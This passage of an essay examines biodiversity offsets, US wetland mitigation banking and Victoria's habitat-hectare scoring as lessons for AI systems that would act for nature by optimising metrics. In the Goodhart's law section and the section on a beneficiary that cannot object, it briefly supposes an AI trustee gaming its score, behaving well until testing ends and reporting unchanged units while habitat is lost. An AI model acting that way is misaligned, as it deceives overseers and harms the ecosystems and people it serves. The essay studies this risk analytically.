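# Biodiversity offsets and nature metrics as warnings for an AI trustee's objectives

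## Offsets, nature metrics and the idea of an AI that acts for nature

A biodiversity offset is conservation work in one place that compensates for damage a development does in another. A company that fills a marsh to build a warehouse might pay to restore a marsh elsewhere, or to protect one that somebody would otherwise drain. The practice began in the 1970s as a response to the loss of wetlands in the United States and of natural-looking landscapes in Germany. Governments needed ways to score nature for these exchanges, and they now score it in acres, habitat units, credits and money.

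These scores may soon also serve as objectives for AI systems. Several groups have proposed systems that act on behalf of an animal, a species or an ecosystem, and one company has tried the idea with gorillas. Such a system needs an objective, but its beneficiary cannot specify one. A score that laws and markets already recognise is an obvious candidate. How people behaved when governments rewarded them for raising such scores is therefore evidence of how an AI system might behave if told to raise them.

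### Offsets and their common unit

The OECD's survey *Biodiversity offsets* places offsets last in a sequence called the mitigation hierarchy. A developer first avoids harm, for instance by routing a road around an important habitat, then minimises the harm it cannot avoid, and then restores what it can on the development site. Offsets are only for the damage that remains. The OECD rates avoidance as the most effective step, which makes sense because leaving a marsh unfilled does not require predicting whether a replacement will grow.

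The usual goal is no net loss, where the gains from offsets at least equal the losses from development. A net gain policy requires gains to exceed losses. Enhancement offsets produce gains by improving a degraded place, such as by removing a dam or replanting a forest, while averted-loss offsets protect an existing place that is forecast to decline without protection. The developer can do the work itself or buy credits from a mitigation bank, a third party that holds a stock of measured gains and takes over the liability. In some countries, the developer can instead pay a fee that an agency spends on conservation. The OECD notes that such fees often fall outside a strict definition of offsetting, because nobody measures whether the gain matches the loss.

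The OECD reports a count by the researchers Bull and Strange of around 13,000 offset projects worldwide, which cover some 150,000 square kilometres, about the area of Bangladesh. Three very large projects account for about 40% of the area, while more than 90% of offset sites are smaller than one square kilometre. Regulation drives over 99% of the projects, and at least 42 countries require offsets in some circumstances. *Offsetting biodiversity loss*, a post that accompanied the count, cautions against reading the total as a conservation success, since the area represents efforts to make up for damage elsewhere. A count of projects also cannot show whether the duty to offset makes developers avoid damage in the first place, which the post treats as the more important question.

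This trade depends on a common unit. The Carbon Brief journalist Chandrasekhar, in *In-depth Q&A*, describes offsetting as a system that places a value on a habitat, plant or animal so that people can buy and sell the resulting units. No two places are alike, so without a common unit nobody could say whether a restored marsh makes up for a lost one. Suppose the unit is hectares multiplied by a quality score between 0 and 1. Ten hectares of old meadow with a quality of 0.8 come to 8 units, and so do twenty hectares of young scrub with a quality of 0.4, so the scrub would count as a full replacement for the meadow.

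Whatever the formula omits has a price of zero. If it ignores the age of the soil and the distance a newt must walk to the next pond, a developer looking for the cheapest 8 units has no reason to provide old soil or nearby ponds. A more detailed formula would count more of these things, but fewer sites would then qualify as equivalent, which would make trading harder. The units in actual use, including American wetland credits, the habitat hectares of Victoria in Australia and England's biodiversity units, are all compromises between detail and ease of trading.

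### Gains measured against what would have happened

A unit measures how much habitat a place holds, but not how much of that habitat exists because of the offset. Working that out requires a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the site without the offset. A gain is additional if it would not have occurred in the counterfactual.

Suppose a developer clears a wood of 50 hectares and, to compensate, protects a second wood of 100 hectares. The scheme forecasts that without protection, farmers would clear 60 hectares of the second wood over twenty years. The developer earns credit for 60 hectares against a loss of 50, and the scheme records a net gain of 10. Now suppose the forecast was wrong, and farmers would have cleared only 10 hectares. Protection has then saved 10 hectares and the development has destroyed 50, a net loss of 40. An observer returning after twenty years could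 not tell the two cases apart by looking, because both leave one wood of 100 hectares where there were two totalling 150.

Nobody ever observes the counterfactual, so someone has to estimate it, and that party may profit from a pessimistic estimate. Researchers can check the estimate later by looking at similar woods that received no protection, but by then the first wood is gone. Even when the forecast is right, the "net gain" of 10 hectares is a gain only relative to a predicted decline, and the total area of woodland still falls by a third. The OECD therefore recommends that policies aim for absolute no net loss, measured against the present state of nature, rather than relative no net loss.

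These worries concern a common practice. In figures the OECD takes from Bull and Strange, about 20% of offsets rely on averted loss alone and another 46% combine it with restoration. Restoration needs a counterfactual too, because a field that was already turning back into woodland would have gained trees without any funding.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

A habitat unit is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. In a 1975 discussion of British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) begins with the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

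Neither wording explains why the collapse happens, and there is more than one reason. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who wants states of the world in which some goal, G, is high. The regulator cannot observe G and so acts on a metric, M, for example by accepting only states where M exceeds a threshold. The paper distinguishes four ways this goes wrong.

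The regressional kind requires only an imprecise measurement. If M equals G plus random error, choosing high values of M also means choosing large errors. When the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, the expected value of G is half of M, so a site that scores 10 points above average will on average be only 5 points better. If an official buys the ten best of a thousand meadows after a one-day survey of each, some of the ten will have been chosen because the survey happened to fall on a good day. Choosing by score still beats choosing at random here, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard the shortfall as unavoidable with any inexact metric. But the effect depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows that if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme values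 of the goal, the correlation between score and goal turns negative among the top scores, so a higher score there indicates a worse result.

In the extremal kind, selection leads to conditions unlike those in which anyone checked the metric. The original relationship may have been a simplification that served well enough in the ordinary range, or the world may work differently beyond it. *Bird numbers might track the health of ordinary marshes, while the marsh with the most birds of all is the one beside a rubbish tip, crowded with gulls.*

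The causal kind arises when someone intervenes on one of two quantities that rise and fall together without either causing the other. Raising the first then leaves the second unchanged. For example, thick trunks and rare fungi both come with a forest's age, so a manager who fertilises young trees gets thick trunks but no rare fungi. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even when the regulator understood the original relationship perfectly, because the regulator's own action changes it.

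The adversarial kind involves somebody else, with other goals, who responds to the metric. It includes the so-called cobra effect, after a story from colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. *A landowner who expects payment for restoring ponds might drain a healthy pond before the first survey.*

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of unsolved problems in the theory of AI agents, suggests that these failures tend to set in at different stages as optimisation grows stronger, with regressional failures first, followed by causal, extremal and adversarial ones. If this is roughly right, a metric's success under weak optimisation gives little reason to trust it under strong optimisation. An adversary may even have reason to behave well until the testing is over. Manheim and Garrabrant say the problem is especially critical for AI because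 AI increases the power that goes into optimising the proxy.

An AI system that manages land for a score could meet every one of these. Like the regulator in the theory, it would select sites and intervene in them, and it would deal with landowners who have their own goals. If its makers reward it for the score, it also relates to them as a landowner does to the regulator.

### Human guardians

In existing models for such a system, the representatives are human. In September 2022 Faith in Nature, a British maker of soap and hair products, changed its constitution to give nature a voice and a vote on its board. The University of Essex's *Essex academic helps first company to appoint nature to management board* (2022) likens the arrangement to a guardian who acts for a child in court. According to the law firm Boodle Hatfield's *Nature takes a seat in the boardroom* (2022), the board must include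 at least one "Nature Guardian", and nature means the natural world and all the non-human species in it. The guardian has the fairly modest duty of making sure that the board gives "due consideration" to the company's environmental impact. The guardian also has the same legal duties as any other director, including the duty to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, as the lawyer Simon Tilling explained in Steptoe's *The Guardian Quotes Simon Tilling on Company's Decision to Appoint Director*.

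These terms contain no score, and the guardian exercises judgement instead. Brontie Ansell, a lawyer who was one of the company's first guardians, told the law firm Gowling WLG that speaking for a river or a species is probably the least controversial element of the role. Ansell said that deciding what is in nature's best interests is probably the most difficult philosophical element.

The National Infrastructure Commission for Wales, which advises ministers on needs up to eighty years ahead, ran into the same difficulty when it included a Nature Guardian in its discussions for six months in 2025. According to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *National Infrastructure Commission for Wales*, the Commission's report of January 2026 found a "subtle and uneven" but real change in the questions that members asked and in how openly they discussed trade-offs. The pilot also raised the questions of who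 authorises a guardian and whether one person can represent all of nature. The Commission's answer was a more limited role, in which a guardian need not take decisions for nature and can help by asking good questions and drawing on several kinds of knowledge.

FutureEverything's *Nature on the Board* (2025), a guide for social enterprises that want to follow Faith in Nature's example, lists "use of AI" beside fixed and rotating human guardians as a way to represent nature. In the guide, FutureEverything also tells organisations to publish ecological, financial and governance benchmarks for the next three to five years. FutureEverything, a British arts organisation, made nature a voting director in October 2025. It closed the following April, as Eco Jurisprudence Monitor's *FutureEverything (UK): nature on the board* records, well before a three-year benchmark could have come due.

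### Software that acts for animals, rivers and trees

An AI advocate for nature, or AI trustee, is an AI system appointed to act for an ecosystem or species that can neither instruct nor correct it. The most developed proposal comes from Jonathan Ledgard, a writer and former foreign correspondent. In *Interspecies Money* (2021), he argues that wild species fare badly in the market economy because they own nothing, and he proposes a new central bank that would issue a digital currency for them. Each animal or herd would have a "digital twin", an online identity that holds its money. Human and computational proxies would spend the money according to the animal's simple preferences.

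Ledgard gives the example of a Nubian giraffe with about $32,000 in its wallet. Software recognises the giraffe by its face, gait and markings, and follows its condition through rangers' phones, camera traps, drones and satellites. The money pays herders to keep cattle away from water holes, villagers to plant trees, and people who report accurate sightings of giraffes. So that others can judge the results, the holder of the wallet has to give up-to-date proof of its own condition and of the delivery of whatever it has bought. Ledgard sees some of the dangers. A community might hold a rare animal hostage for higher payments, or somebody might defraud the treasury, and both would be adversarial failures in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. The essay also connects the scheme to offsets, suggesting that a private reserve in Latin America might fetch a higher price as an offset if the data proved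 that it supported a growing number of species.

Ledgard's company, Tehanu, tried a small version in Rwanda. In August 2024 a family of mountain gorillas in Volcanoes National Park received a digital identity and a wallet, with Tehanu as trustee, according to Brookings' *Interspecies money is here*, an op-ed by supporters of the idea. *Gorillas with Digital Wallets?* (2025), by Tehanu's technical partner Adastra, counts 19 gorillas and describes a model that analysed hundreds of scientific papers and field data to rank the animals' needs, including safety, food and health. Face recognition reached a reported 93% accuracy and the money came from existing conservation funds, according to ExplorersWeb's *Startup Uses AI to Give Animals Bank Accounts*. Local people carried out tasks that met the needs the model identified, and Finextra's *Tehanu completes world's first interspecies money transfer*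 reports that they received mobile payments on completion.

The trustee reviewed papers and field data, decided which needs came first, and released money for finished tasks. Finishing a task does not necessarily benefit the gorillas. To show a benefit, Tehanu would need to estimate carefully how the gorillas would have fared without the payments, because conservation work was already increasing the number of mountain gorillas before the payments began.

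Adastra makes a stronger claim, that the model uncovered the gorillas' true priorities more accurately than scientists did because it lacks human bias. It is hard to see what could support this. The developers compared the model's ranking with expert assessments, but where the two disagree, the comparison does not show which is right, and the gorillas cannot tell us. A third measure, such as health or breeding success, might settle it, but that measure would then be the real standard, and one would have to ask how good a proxy it is.

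The supporters writing for Brookings want to reach 100 species by 2030, with elephants in rural India and ancient beech trees in Romania next. They call for a robust way to select trustees and guardrails that keep them to their duties. The beeches will be a harder test than the gorillas, because gorillas behave in ways that suggest what they want.

Other projects give nature a voice but no powers. In the German town of Giessen, a sculpture lets the public talk with an avatar of the river Lahn. *Nature AI Avatars* describes how a language model there uses live readings from sensors in the water when visitors ask for them. At Oxford, Calvo presents Ambassador Trees, a design project that combines plant sensing, environmental monitoring and AI to support communication between people and the natural world. *S.A.N. (Sentient Advocate of Nature)*, created by the film studio Goodbye Monkey, is an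 AI orangutan that campaigns for rainforests and has helped to raise over $100,000. The avatar and the orangutan inform or persuade people, who can judge them by their answers or the money they raise, but neither manages an ecosystem.

Even a voice for nature can do harm if the wrong people control it. Global Justice Ecology Project's *Indigenous Peoples vs Unethical AI* warns that AI-translated trees and whales could become "ventriloquist's dummies" that ask polluters to take over Indigenous peoples' forests in the name of offsetting. ExplorersWeb quotes a rule from a 1979 IBM training manual that a computer must never make a management decision, because nobody can hold it to account.

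### A beneficiary that cannot object

A person with a bad lawyer can complain or hire another. A child cannot always do so but may be able to criticize its guardian after growing up, whereas a marsh will never be able to criticize its trustee. Those who appoint the trustee must therefore supervise it without the client's help, and they will want something they can check without relying on the trustee's word. A number is convenient because it lets a funder compare two trustees, helps a court decide whether a trustee has kept to its duty, and gives an engineer something definite to put into the software. The benchmarks in FutureEverything's guide and the proof of condition in Ledgard's scheme both serve this purpose.

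Choosing a score also settles disagreements about the goal, often without anyone noticing them, and a river cannot object afterwards. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator has a true goal and merely lacks full knowledge of it. With a river, people disagree about the goal itself. Some want more fish, others want the floods back, and the two may conflict.

Because the client cannot speak, the usual protection against a bad proxy is also missing. When an agent pursues the wrong thing on a person's behalf, the person generally notices that the results are disappointing, whatever the figures show. Demski and Garrabrant consider it very hard to supervise a successor more capable than oneself, even though in their cases the one who delegates is usually also the one who wants the result. If an AI trustee exchanged the old meadow for twenty hectares of scrub, it would report an unchanged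 8 units, and with no complaint from the client, somebody would have to inspect the field to discover the loss. Offset regulators have supervised developers under this condition since the 1970s, and one of their longest records concerns US wetlands.

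## United States wetlands: acres and credits in place of working wetlands

Anyone in the United States who wants to fill a wetland to build a road or a housing estate needs a permit under Section 404 of the Clean Water Act of 1972. The Army Corps of Engineers issues the permits and runs the programme with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1989 President George H. W. Bush declared "no net loss" of wetlands a goal of his administration, and the two agencies adopted it the following year. *Evaluation of Wetland Area Gains and Losses under the US Clean Water Act* (Inkinen, Coria and colleagues, 2023) reports that the goal covered wetland "functions and values" in early policy documents and "acreage and function" in later ones. Functions are what a wetland does, such as storing floodwater, filtering pollutants and sheltering animals. The goal has therefore always included functions,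 although area is by far the easiest part to count.

### From permit to credit

Applicants must follow the mitigation hierarchy, and the Corps decides how much compensation they owe for the remaining damage. In Louisiana, the Corps uses its own scoring tool to quantify both the damage and the compensation required (Lally, 2024).

The developer can then restore a wetland itself, pay a fee or buy credits from a mitigation bank. To set up a bank, a firm finds a site, often farmland, and negotiates an agreement with a team of federal and state officials. The agreement sets how many credits the site can earn, what standards its water and plants must meet, and the area, usually based on a watershed, where the firm may sell the credits. Approval takes two to five years. The firm puts the land under a permanent easement that restricts development, carries out the work and monitors the results, typically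 for five years. When the site meets its standards, the Corps releases credits for sale, then deducts them from the bank's ledger as developers buy them. (Conservation banks, which are common in California, sell similar credits for endangered species.) The main protection against failure is thus to withhold credits until the site shows results, whereas England's metric uses risk multipliers to discount promised habitat in advance.

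A credit is roughly an acre of wetland adjusted for its type and for the work done on it. *Environmental offsetting* (Vaz, Coria and Inkinen, 2026) explains that the conversion from acres to credits depends on the expected improvement in function, the chance of success and the rarity of the habitat. Credits do not directly reflect what a function is worth to people, such as how many houses a marsh protects from flooding.

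Five kinds of work can earn credits. Only two add wetland area, establishment, which makes a wetland where there was none, and re-establishment, which brings back one that has disappeared. Rehabilitation repairs the natural functions of a degraded wetland, enhancement improves selected functions of an existing one, and preservation protects a wetland from a threat.

### A surplus on paper

The National Research Council's *Compensating for Wetland Losses Under the Clean Water Act* (2001), written by a committee of scientists, was the first thorough review of the programme. According to official figures, each year between 1993 and 2000 the Corps allowed developers to fill about 24,000 acres and required 42,000 acres of compensation, or 1.8 acres for every acre lost.

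The committee could not establish how much of that compensation existed. The Corps had no adequate data on the state of the replacement wetlands and none on the functions that the filled ones had performed. Earlier research suggested that developers often never began the required work or failed to meet the terms of their permits. The committee concluded that the programme was not achieving no net loss of wetland functions, and that nobody could calculate the size of the shortfall from the records. It also noted that the country was losing wetlands at only about a quarter of the previous decade's rate. The permits may have contributed to the slowdown, but the data were too poor to establish whether they had.

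Some sites met every permit condition and were still poor wetlands. A site had to be wet enough to count as a wetland under the permit, so builders had much more reason to fear it being too dry than too wet. Even honest builders therefore had reason to dig ponds that stayed flooded all year, and many did. Water levels in most natural wetlands rise and fall with the seasons, and some wetlands dry out so far that they do not meet the legal definition every year. In some places a seasonal marsh would have served the watershed better than a pond, but it would have been more likely to fail inspection.

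Permits also seldom required more than five years of monitoring, though the committee estimated that some sites need up to twenty years to reach their functional goals. It knew of no effective way to restore fens and bogs, and strongly recommended that developers avoid them.

### The case for banks

Developers did most of the compensation work that the committee reviewed, usually on or near the building site. This is a bad place for a new marsh because the development has often altered the flow of water the marsh would need. The committee saw some advantages in having a third party do the work, but it did not endorse any one arrangement.

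The arguments for banks are fairly strong. A bank's owner restores wetlands for a living, and regulators can require the owner to finish before the damage occurs, so they can check whether the marsh has grown before accepting it as a replacement. Banks are also easier to inspect. In Vaz and colleagues' data for 2012 to 2020, the average damaged site covered 1.35 hectares and the average bank covered 197. In 2008 the Corps and the EPA made banks the preferred method. Developers' own projects fell from about 60% of compensation that year to 31% by 2020, when banks accounted for more than half.

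Levrel, Scemama and Vaissière (2017) used interviews and programme data to examine how Florida manages the risks of wetland banking. They concluded that the state's mix of market and regulation enforces compensation more effectively than critics often assume. They also found that the distance between damaged wetlands and their replacements had grown, and left open whether banking achieves no net loss.

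### Four hundred banks and 141 that never opened

Inkinen and colleagues tried to answer that question for the whole country. They needed to estimate what would have happened to the land in mitigation banks if the banks had not been created. The 2008 rule does not help with this. According to the Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Why Offsets on Public Lands is a Bad Idea*, the rule never uses the word "additionality", though the idea is implicit.

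The researchers compared the 400 completed banks in their sample with 141 proposed banks whose owners had applied for approval and then withdrawn, usually because of an ownership dispute or because the project needed a major redesign to protect neighbouring land or water. The withdrawn sites had about as much cropland to convert as the completed banks. The researchers traced new wetlands on satellite and aerial images and dated each change with a separate series of satellite measurements from 1995 to 2020. They then subtracted the change at the withdrawn sites from the change at the completed banks.

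New wetland appeared on about 4% of the land at the withdrawn sites. After adjusting for differences between states, the researchers found that the increase at the banks was larger by 24 percentage points of site area, or 19,080 acres across the sample (95% confidence interval: 14,310 to 24,645). They had counted 20,054 acres of new wetland on the images, so by this estimate nearly all of it was additional. A different method, which follows the sites year by year, gives 20 points, or 15,900 acres.

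Much of the new wetland appeared in the five years before the banks received approval, which could undermine this result because the land might have been getting wetter regardless. Inkinen and colleagues think that owners started work early to sell credits sooner, which is plausible given how long approval takes. When they looked ten years back and assumed that the slow rise in the earliest of those years would have continued without a bank, an effect of 17 points remained, so banks do seem to create wetlands that would not otherwise exist.

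The programme as a whole nevertheless appears to lose wetland area. To estimate the balance, the researchers calculated what share of all credited acres was new wetland and applied that share to the acres represented by the credits developers had bought. They then compared the result with the acres those developers had permanently destroyed. In the November 2023 version of the paper, the net loss between 2012 and 2020 averages 893 acres (about 360 hectares) a year by the first method, with a range of 289 to 1,497 acres, and 1,285 acres (about 520 hectares) a year by the year-by-year method, with a range of 924 to 1,645 acres. The figures cover only damage for which private banks supplied all the compensation.

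Total wetland area can shrink even when banks are honest, because credits can come from existing wetlands. Suppose a bank turns 30 acres of cropland into marsh and improves 70 acres of existing marsh. A developer fills 50 acres elsewhere and buys all the bank's credits. The country now has 20 fewer acres of wetland, even though the bank delivered everything it promised.

Inkinen and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound because they treat each new acre as fully equal to an acre destroyed, which they consider unlikely. If new marshes do less than old ones, the true deficit is larger. Improvements to existing wetlands offset some of the loss, but the estimates leave them out because they add function without adding area. The researchers therefore describe the lost area as a gap that better quality would have to fill. Nobody has measured whether wetland quality has improved enough nationwide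 to fill it.

### What the credits pay for

The mix of new and existing wetland depends on the price of land. Inkinen and colleagues found gains of up to 60% of site area in Corps districts with plenty of cheap farmland, and almost none in some others, where firms earned their credits by improving existing wetlands. They regard this as the market working as designed. Firms choose the cheaper way to earn credits, and the rules let them trade lost area for improved quality. The researchers suggest awarding more credits for each acre of new wetland, or requiring developers to buy more credits for each acre they fill. Doubling the requirement might roughly have closed the gap, provided that banks kept to the same mix of work.

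Theis and Poesch (2022) tracked 12,756 credit transactions from 1995 to 2020 in *Assessing Conservation and Mitigation Banking Practices and Associated Gains and Losses*. Over that period, the transactions shifted from making wetlands to repairing them. Establishment's share of each year's transactions fell by about 6 percentage points and re-establishment's by about 10, while rehabilitation's rose from under 5% in the 1990s to between 15% and 20% after 2010. Theis and Poesch also report a significant increase in preservation and enhancement in their abstract, but their own tests show no significant trend in either. Preservation was already common, averaging 29% of transactions a year.

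Their study also used a misleading score. They divided the area of each offset by the area of the damage and treated a ratio of about 1 as no net loss. By this measure, preservation was the type of offset most likely to show a gain, and establishment was among the most likely to show a loss. This is probably because regulators ask for many protected acres in exchange for each acre destroyed, but far fewer new ones. If a developer fills one acre of wetland and pays to protect ten that already exist, the ratio is 10 to 1, even though the country has one less acre of wetland.

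Theis and Poesch therefore also compared the kind of loss with the kind of gain in the 4,331 transactions that had enough information. The two matched in 79.5% of wetland transactions. When they didn't match, it was usually because a developer had destroyed habitat and paid for preservation. The rest of the records are hard to assess because only about 15% of the extracted transactions listed the size of both the damage and the offset.

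Streams fared worse. Land for new streams is scarce and large projects are expensive, so most stream credits come from work on existing streams. About a quarter of stream transactions offset a loss of both habitat and function with a gain in function alone. When a developer buries one stream in a culvert and a bank repairs another, the stream network becomes shorter. About a tenth of stream transactions provided more than the damage required.

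### Which plants come back

Area and type of work still leave out what lives in a wetland. Botanists in the United States score each plant species by how closely it is tied to undisturbed habitat, from 0 for weeds that thrive beside car parks to 10 for plants that survive only in pristine places.

*Plant communities in wetland mitigation banks* (Tillman et al., 2022) compared 20 banks in the Chicago region with 114 natural wetlands of varying quality and found that the banks' plant communities had greater conservation value than those of the most degraded natural sites. A developer who fills a badly degraded wetland and buys credits from a bank may well leave the region's plants better off.

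But developers also fill good wetlands, and Tillman and Matthews (2023), in *Evaluating the ability of wetland mitigation banks to replace plant species lost*, asked whether banks bring back the same species. They simulated destroying natural wetlands in Illinois and replacing them with real banks under several rules, including a ban on swapping one habitat type for another. The Illinois Water Resources Center's project summary, *Evaluating the ability of wetland mitigation banks in the Chicago region* (2024), reports that banks replace fewer than half of the native species affected. The losses fall mainly on the plants hardest to find elsewhere. The Florida public radio station WLRN (2025) reports that species scoring 0 to 2 were four times more likely to be replaced than those scoring 8 to 10. Matthews told the station that he expects the same pattern in other regions.

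If every bank grows the same hardy plants, wetlands in a region will become more alike. The Illinois simulation shows which species go missing but does not directly measure how similar the sites are to one another. Broader research on restoration makes the worry reasonable. In *Overcoming Biotic Homogenization in Restoration*, Holl, Luong and Brancalion review extensive evidence that restored landscapes often hold fewer species across a whole region than intact ones do. They attribute this partly to planting widespread species that are easy to grow and likely to survive. *Environmental filters may mitigate biotic homogenization in created wetlands*, a survey of 23 compensatory wetlands in Michigan, suggests another cause is that generalist species colonise many new wetlands by themselves. A regulator who checks one site at a time would miss the problem, because each site can have a respectable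 list of species while the region loses its rare ones.

### After the inspectors leave

In Minnesota, the owner of a wetland bank manages the site for five to seven years, meets the standards and collects the credits. After that, the state checks only that the owner respects the easement, and does not record the wetland's condition. For *Condition of Wetland Banks Following Initial Establishment and Active Management* (2025), Powell and Rodacker surveyed 105 wetlands at 68 bank sites in the summers of 2020 and 2021 and graded them by their plants. All the wetlands had been restored six to sixteen years earlier. Both researchers work for the state board that administers the programme and develops some of the banks.

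None of the Minnesota bank wetlands was in exceptional condition; 6% were good, 59% fair and 35% poor. About 45% of the state's other wetlands are exceptional, but most of those are in the little-disturbed north-east. In the two more heavily farmed regions, bank wetlands were in much the same condition as the wetlands around them. In the prairie region, for instance, 44% of bank wetlands were poor, compared with 39% of the others.

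Older sites were in worse condition. About 21% of the wetlands restored six to nine years earlier were poor, compared with 47% of those restored ten or more years earlier. Sites may decline once management stops and invasive plants spread, or the older banks may have been worse from the start, because Minnesota has since tightened its standards. The surveyors visited each site only once, so they could not tell which explanation was right, and their samples were too small for tests of statistical significance.

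The survey does not show that the banks failed to improve their land. Many of the sites had been badly degraded, and a fair marsh may be much better than a drained field. Powell and Rodacker explain that owners tend to choose degraded sites because the larger improvement earns more credits per acre. They add that the standards rewarded a diverse cover of native plants within a few years, rather than the sensitive species that raise a botanical grade. Owners met those standards on land where doing better would have been difficult. Surroundings also seem to matter a lot: 57% of the wetlands with severe human disturbance were poor, compared with 7% of those with moderate disturbance.

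### Cheap land and dry land

Even a perfect copy of a marsh can be in the wrong place, because wetlands reduce flooding in their own drainage area and their value depends on who lives there. Vaz and colleagues compared the sites where developers destroyed wetlands with the sites where banks restored them. Land cost an average of about $156,000 a hectare at the damaged sites and $27,000 at the banks. The damaged sites had also seen nearly twice as many floods, and by one estimate a hectare of wetland there prevented about $7,130 of flood damage a year, against $2,280 at a bank. By that ratio, it would take 3.13 acres at a bank to replace the flood protection of one acre lost, while the Corps usually requires between one and three.

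The Corps is supposed to weigh both costs and benefits when it chooses between a bank and a developer's own project. To test whether it does, the authors examined how its choices varied with differences in land value and flood risk, controlling for lasting differences between its 36 districts and for changes over time. The Corps chose banks more often where they had a larger cost advantage, but differences in flood protection had no detectable effect. Where on-site compensation offered the better combination of cost and flood benefit but the Corps chose a bank anyway, full replacement would have taken about ten acres for every acre lost.

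The Corps may have good reasons for its choices. Under its own rule, it should prefer banks when suitable credits are available. Banks may also be more reliable or better for wildlife, though the study measures neither. Officials might also consider floods earlier, when they decide which banks to approve. Even so, the people who lost flood protection would not get it back, because credits measure how much wetland function a bank has gained without accounting for who lives downstream.

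*Conservation Priorities and Environmental Offsets* (2023), an early version of a study by Aronoff and Rafey, estimated that trade in Florida wetland offsets from 1995 to 2018 produced about $2.2 billion more in net private gains than a strict duty to conserve would have. The published estimate is roughly $2.4 billion, according to the American Economic Association's *Environmental market design* (2026), which also reports that the trade increased total flood damage in the region. The gains went to the developers and bank owners who made the trades, while the extra flooding fell on residents who had no part in them. Vaz and colleagues note that the price of an offset did not always reflect those residents' loss.

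## Victoria and New South Wales: habitat hectares and credit for losses that might not have happened

American wetland credits start from an acre and adjust it. In 2002 the Australian state of Victoria adopted a more ambitious unit, the habitat hectare, which multiplies area by a score for how closely the vegetation resembles an undisturbed stand of the same kind. The state's Native Vegetation Framework aimed for a "net gain" in the extent and quality of native vegetation. People who cleared vegetation had to compensate for it elsewhere, and landowners could sell them credits for looking after their own land. Neighbouring New South Wales built a similar system. Most offset land in both states already had native vegetation, so the value of the offsets depends heavily on what would have happened to that vegetation without them.

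### Scoring a patch of woodland

Parkes, Newell and Cheal set out the habitat hectares method in *Assessing the quality of native vegetation* (2003). All three worked for the state's natural resources department, which wanted a method that people without botanical training could use quickly, whether in a salt marsh with two plant species or in a species-rich woodland. The state road agency sponsored the project that produced the first working version.

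An assessor identifies the type of vegetation and looks up its benchmark, a description of an average mature stand that is apparently long undisturbed. Where no good stand survives, the department works out a benchmark from historical information and similar vegetation. The assessor then scores ten attributes. Seven describe the site and are worth 75 of the 100 points, and the other three describe its surroundings. The table below applies the scoring rules of Parkes and colleagues to an invented 12-hectare patch of woodland on a farm.

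| Attribute | Maximum | What the assessor finds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large trees | 10 | About half the benchmark number, in good health | 6 |
| Canopy cover | 5 | Close to the benchmark and healthy | 5 |
| Understorey | 25 | 70% of the expected plant forms, most of them much reduced | 10 |
| Lack of weeds | 15 | Weeds over 30% of the ground, a minority of them high-threat species | 6 |
| Young woody plants | 10 | Half the woody species regenerating, but few species left | 3 |
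| Leaf litter | 5 | Close to the benchmark, mostly native | 5 |
| Logs | 5 | Nearly all gone for firewood | 0 |
| Patch size | 10 | 12 hectares | 6 |
| Neighbourhood | 10 | Native vegetation on 80% of the land within 100 metres and 40% within 1 and 5 kilometres, mostly disturbed | 3 |
| Distance to core area | 5 | 3 kilometres to the nearest block of more than 50 hectares | 2 |
| Total | 100 | | 46 |

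The patch comes to 12 × 0.46, or about 5.5 habitat hectares. In the department's trials, good remnants occasionally scored above 80, and very poor ones rarely scored below 10.

Because the assessor adds the ten scores together, a gain on one cancels a loss on another. Suppose someone fells every large tree on the patch but leaves enough younger trees to maintain the canopy. The patch loses its 6 points for large trees, but if the trunks stay where they fall, they count as logs and could earn back 5 points under the published scoring rules. Parkes and colleagues told assessors to record each component separately so that later visits could be compared with earlier ones. Those records would show that logs had replaced large trees, but the market trades the total score.

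Parkes and colleagues acknowledged that the total does not show whether a particular species could live on the site or whether a rare species already lives there. Assessors do not count hollows in old trees, because hollows are hard to see from the ground. They estimate how many species each plant form contains without identifying them all. An entirely natural young stand can score lower than a damaged mature one. Parkes and colleagues thought this tolerable because mature features are much easier to lose than to regain.

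McCarthy, Parris and colleagues (2004), in *The habitat hectares approach to vegetation assessment*, expected the method to be more repeatable than subjective judgement. But their first criticism was that measurements of some attributes may contain considerable error, and that the error varies among assessors. They also objected to using a single benchmark for each measure. Parkes and colleagues had already conceded that a fully natural site at the low end of the natural range might score below 100.

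They had also anticipated some of the problems with assessors. Because estimates of plant cover are unreliable, they used broad scoring classes, which make disagreements less frequent but larger. On the invented patch, an assessor who puts weed cover at 24% awards 9 points, and one who puts it at 26% awards 6. If the first also thinks that slightly under half of the understorey forms are much reduced, and the second thinks slightly over half, they differ by another 5 points. The total difference of 8 points is worth about one habitat hectare, or 17% of the lower assessor's result. Both assessors may be honest, but a landowner with credits to sell has a reason to hire the one who gives the higher score.

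### Four kinds of gain

A landowner in Victoria could sell the sum of four gains. Zu Ermgassen, Devenish and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of biodiversity offsetting on native vegetation*, list them with the ecological change that each should bring about:

- Security gain rewards legal protection, such as an agreement that prevents clearing.
- Maintenance gain rewards work that keeps the vegetation from deteriorating, such as removing invasive plants or controlling livestock.
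- Improvement gain rewards work that makes the vegetation better or more extensive, such as planting.
- Prior management gain rewards the landowner for joining the scheme, and no ecological change corresponds to it.

An incentive for landowners to join might be worth offering, since a scheme without them protects nothing. But the state gave this incentive as units that could offset real clearing. A cash payment would have attracted landowners just as well without permitting any clearing.

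The rules also favoured existing vegetation over new. Replanted land earned no prior management gain and less credit for maintenance and improvement. The official justification was that restored vegetation works less well than old vegetation and may fail to establish. That is true, but Zu Ermgassen and colleagues point out that replanting is also much more likely to be additional, and the scoring gave no weight to that. They add that the system still awards more credit for keeping vegetation than for regrowing it, although the state revised its policy in 2013 and 2017.

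### The arithmetic of averted loss

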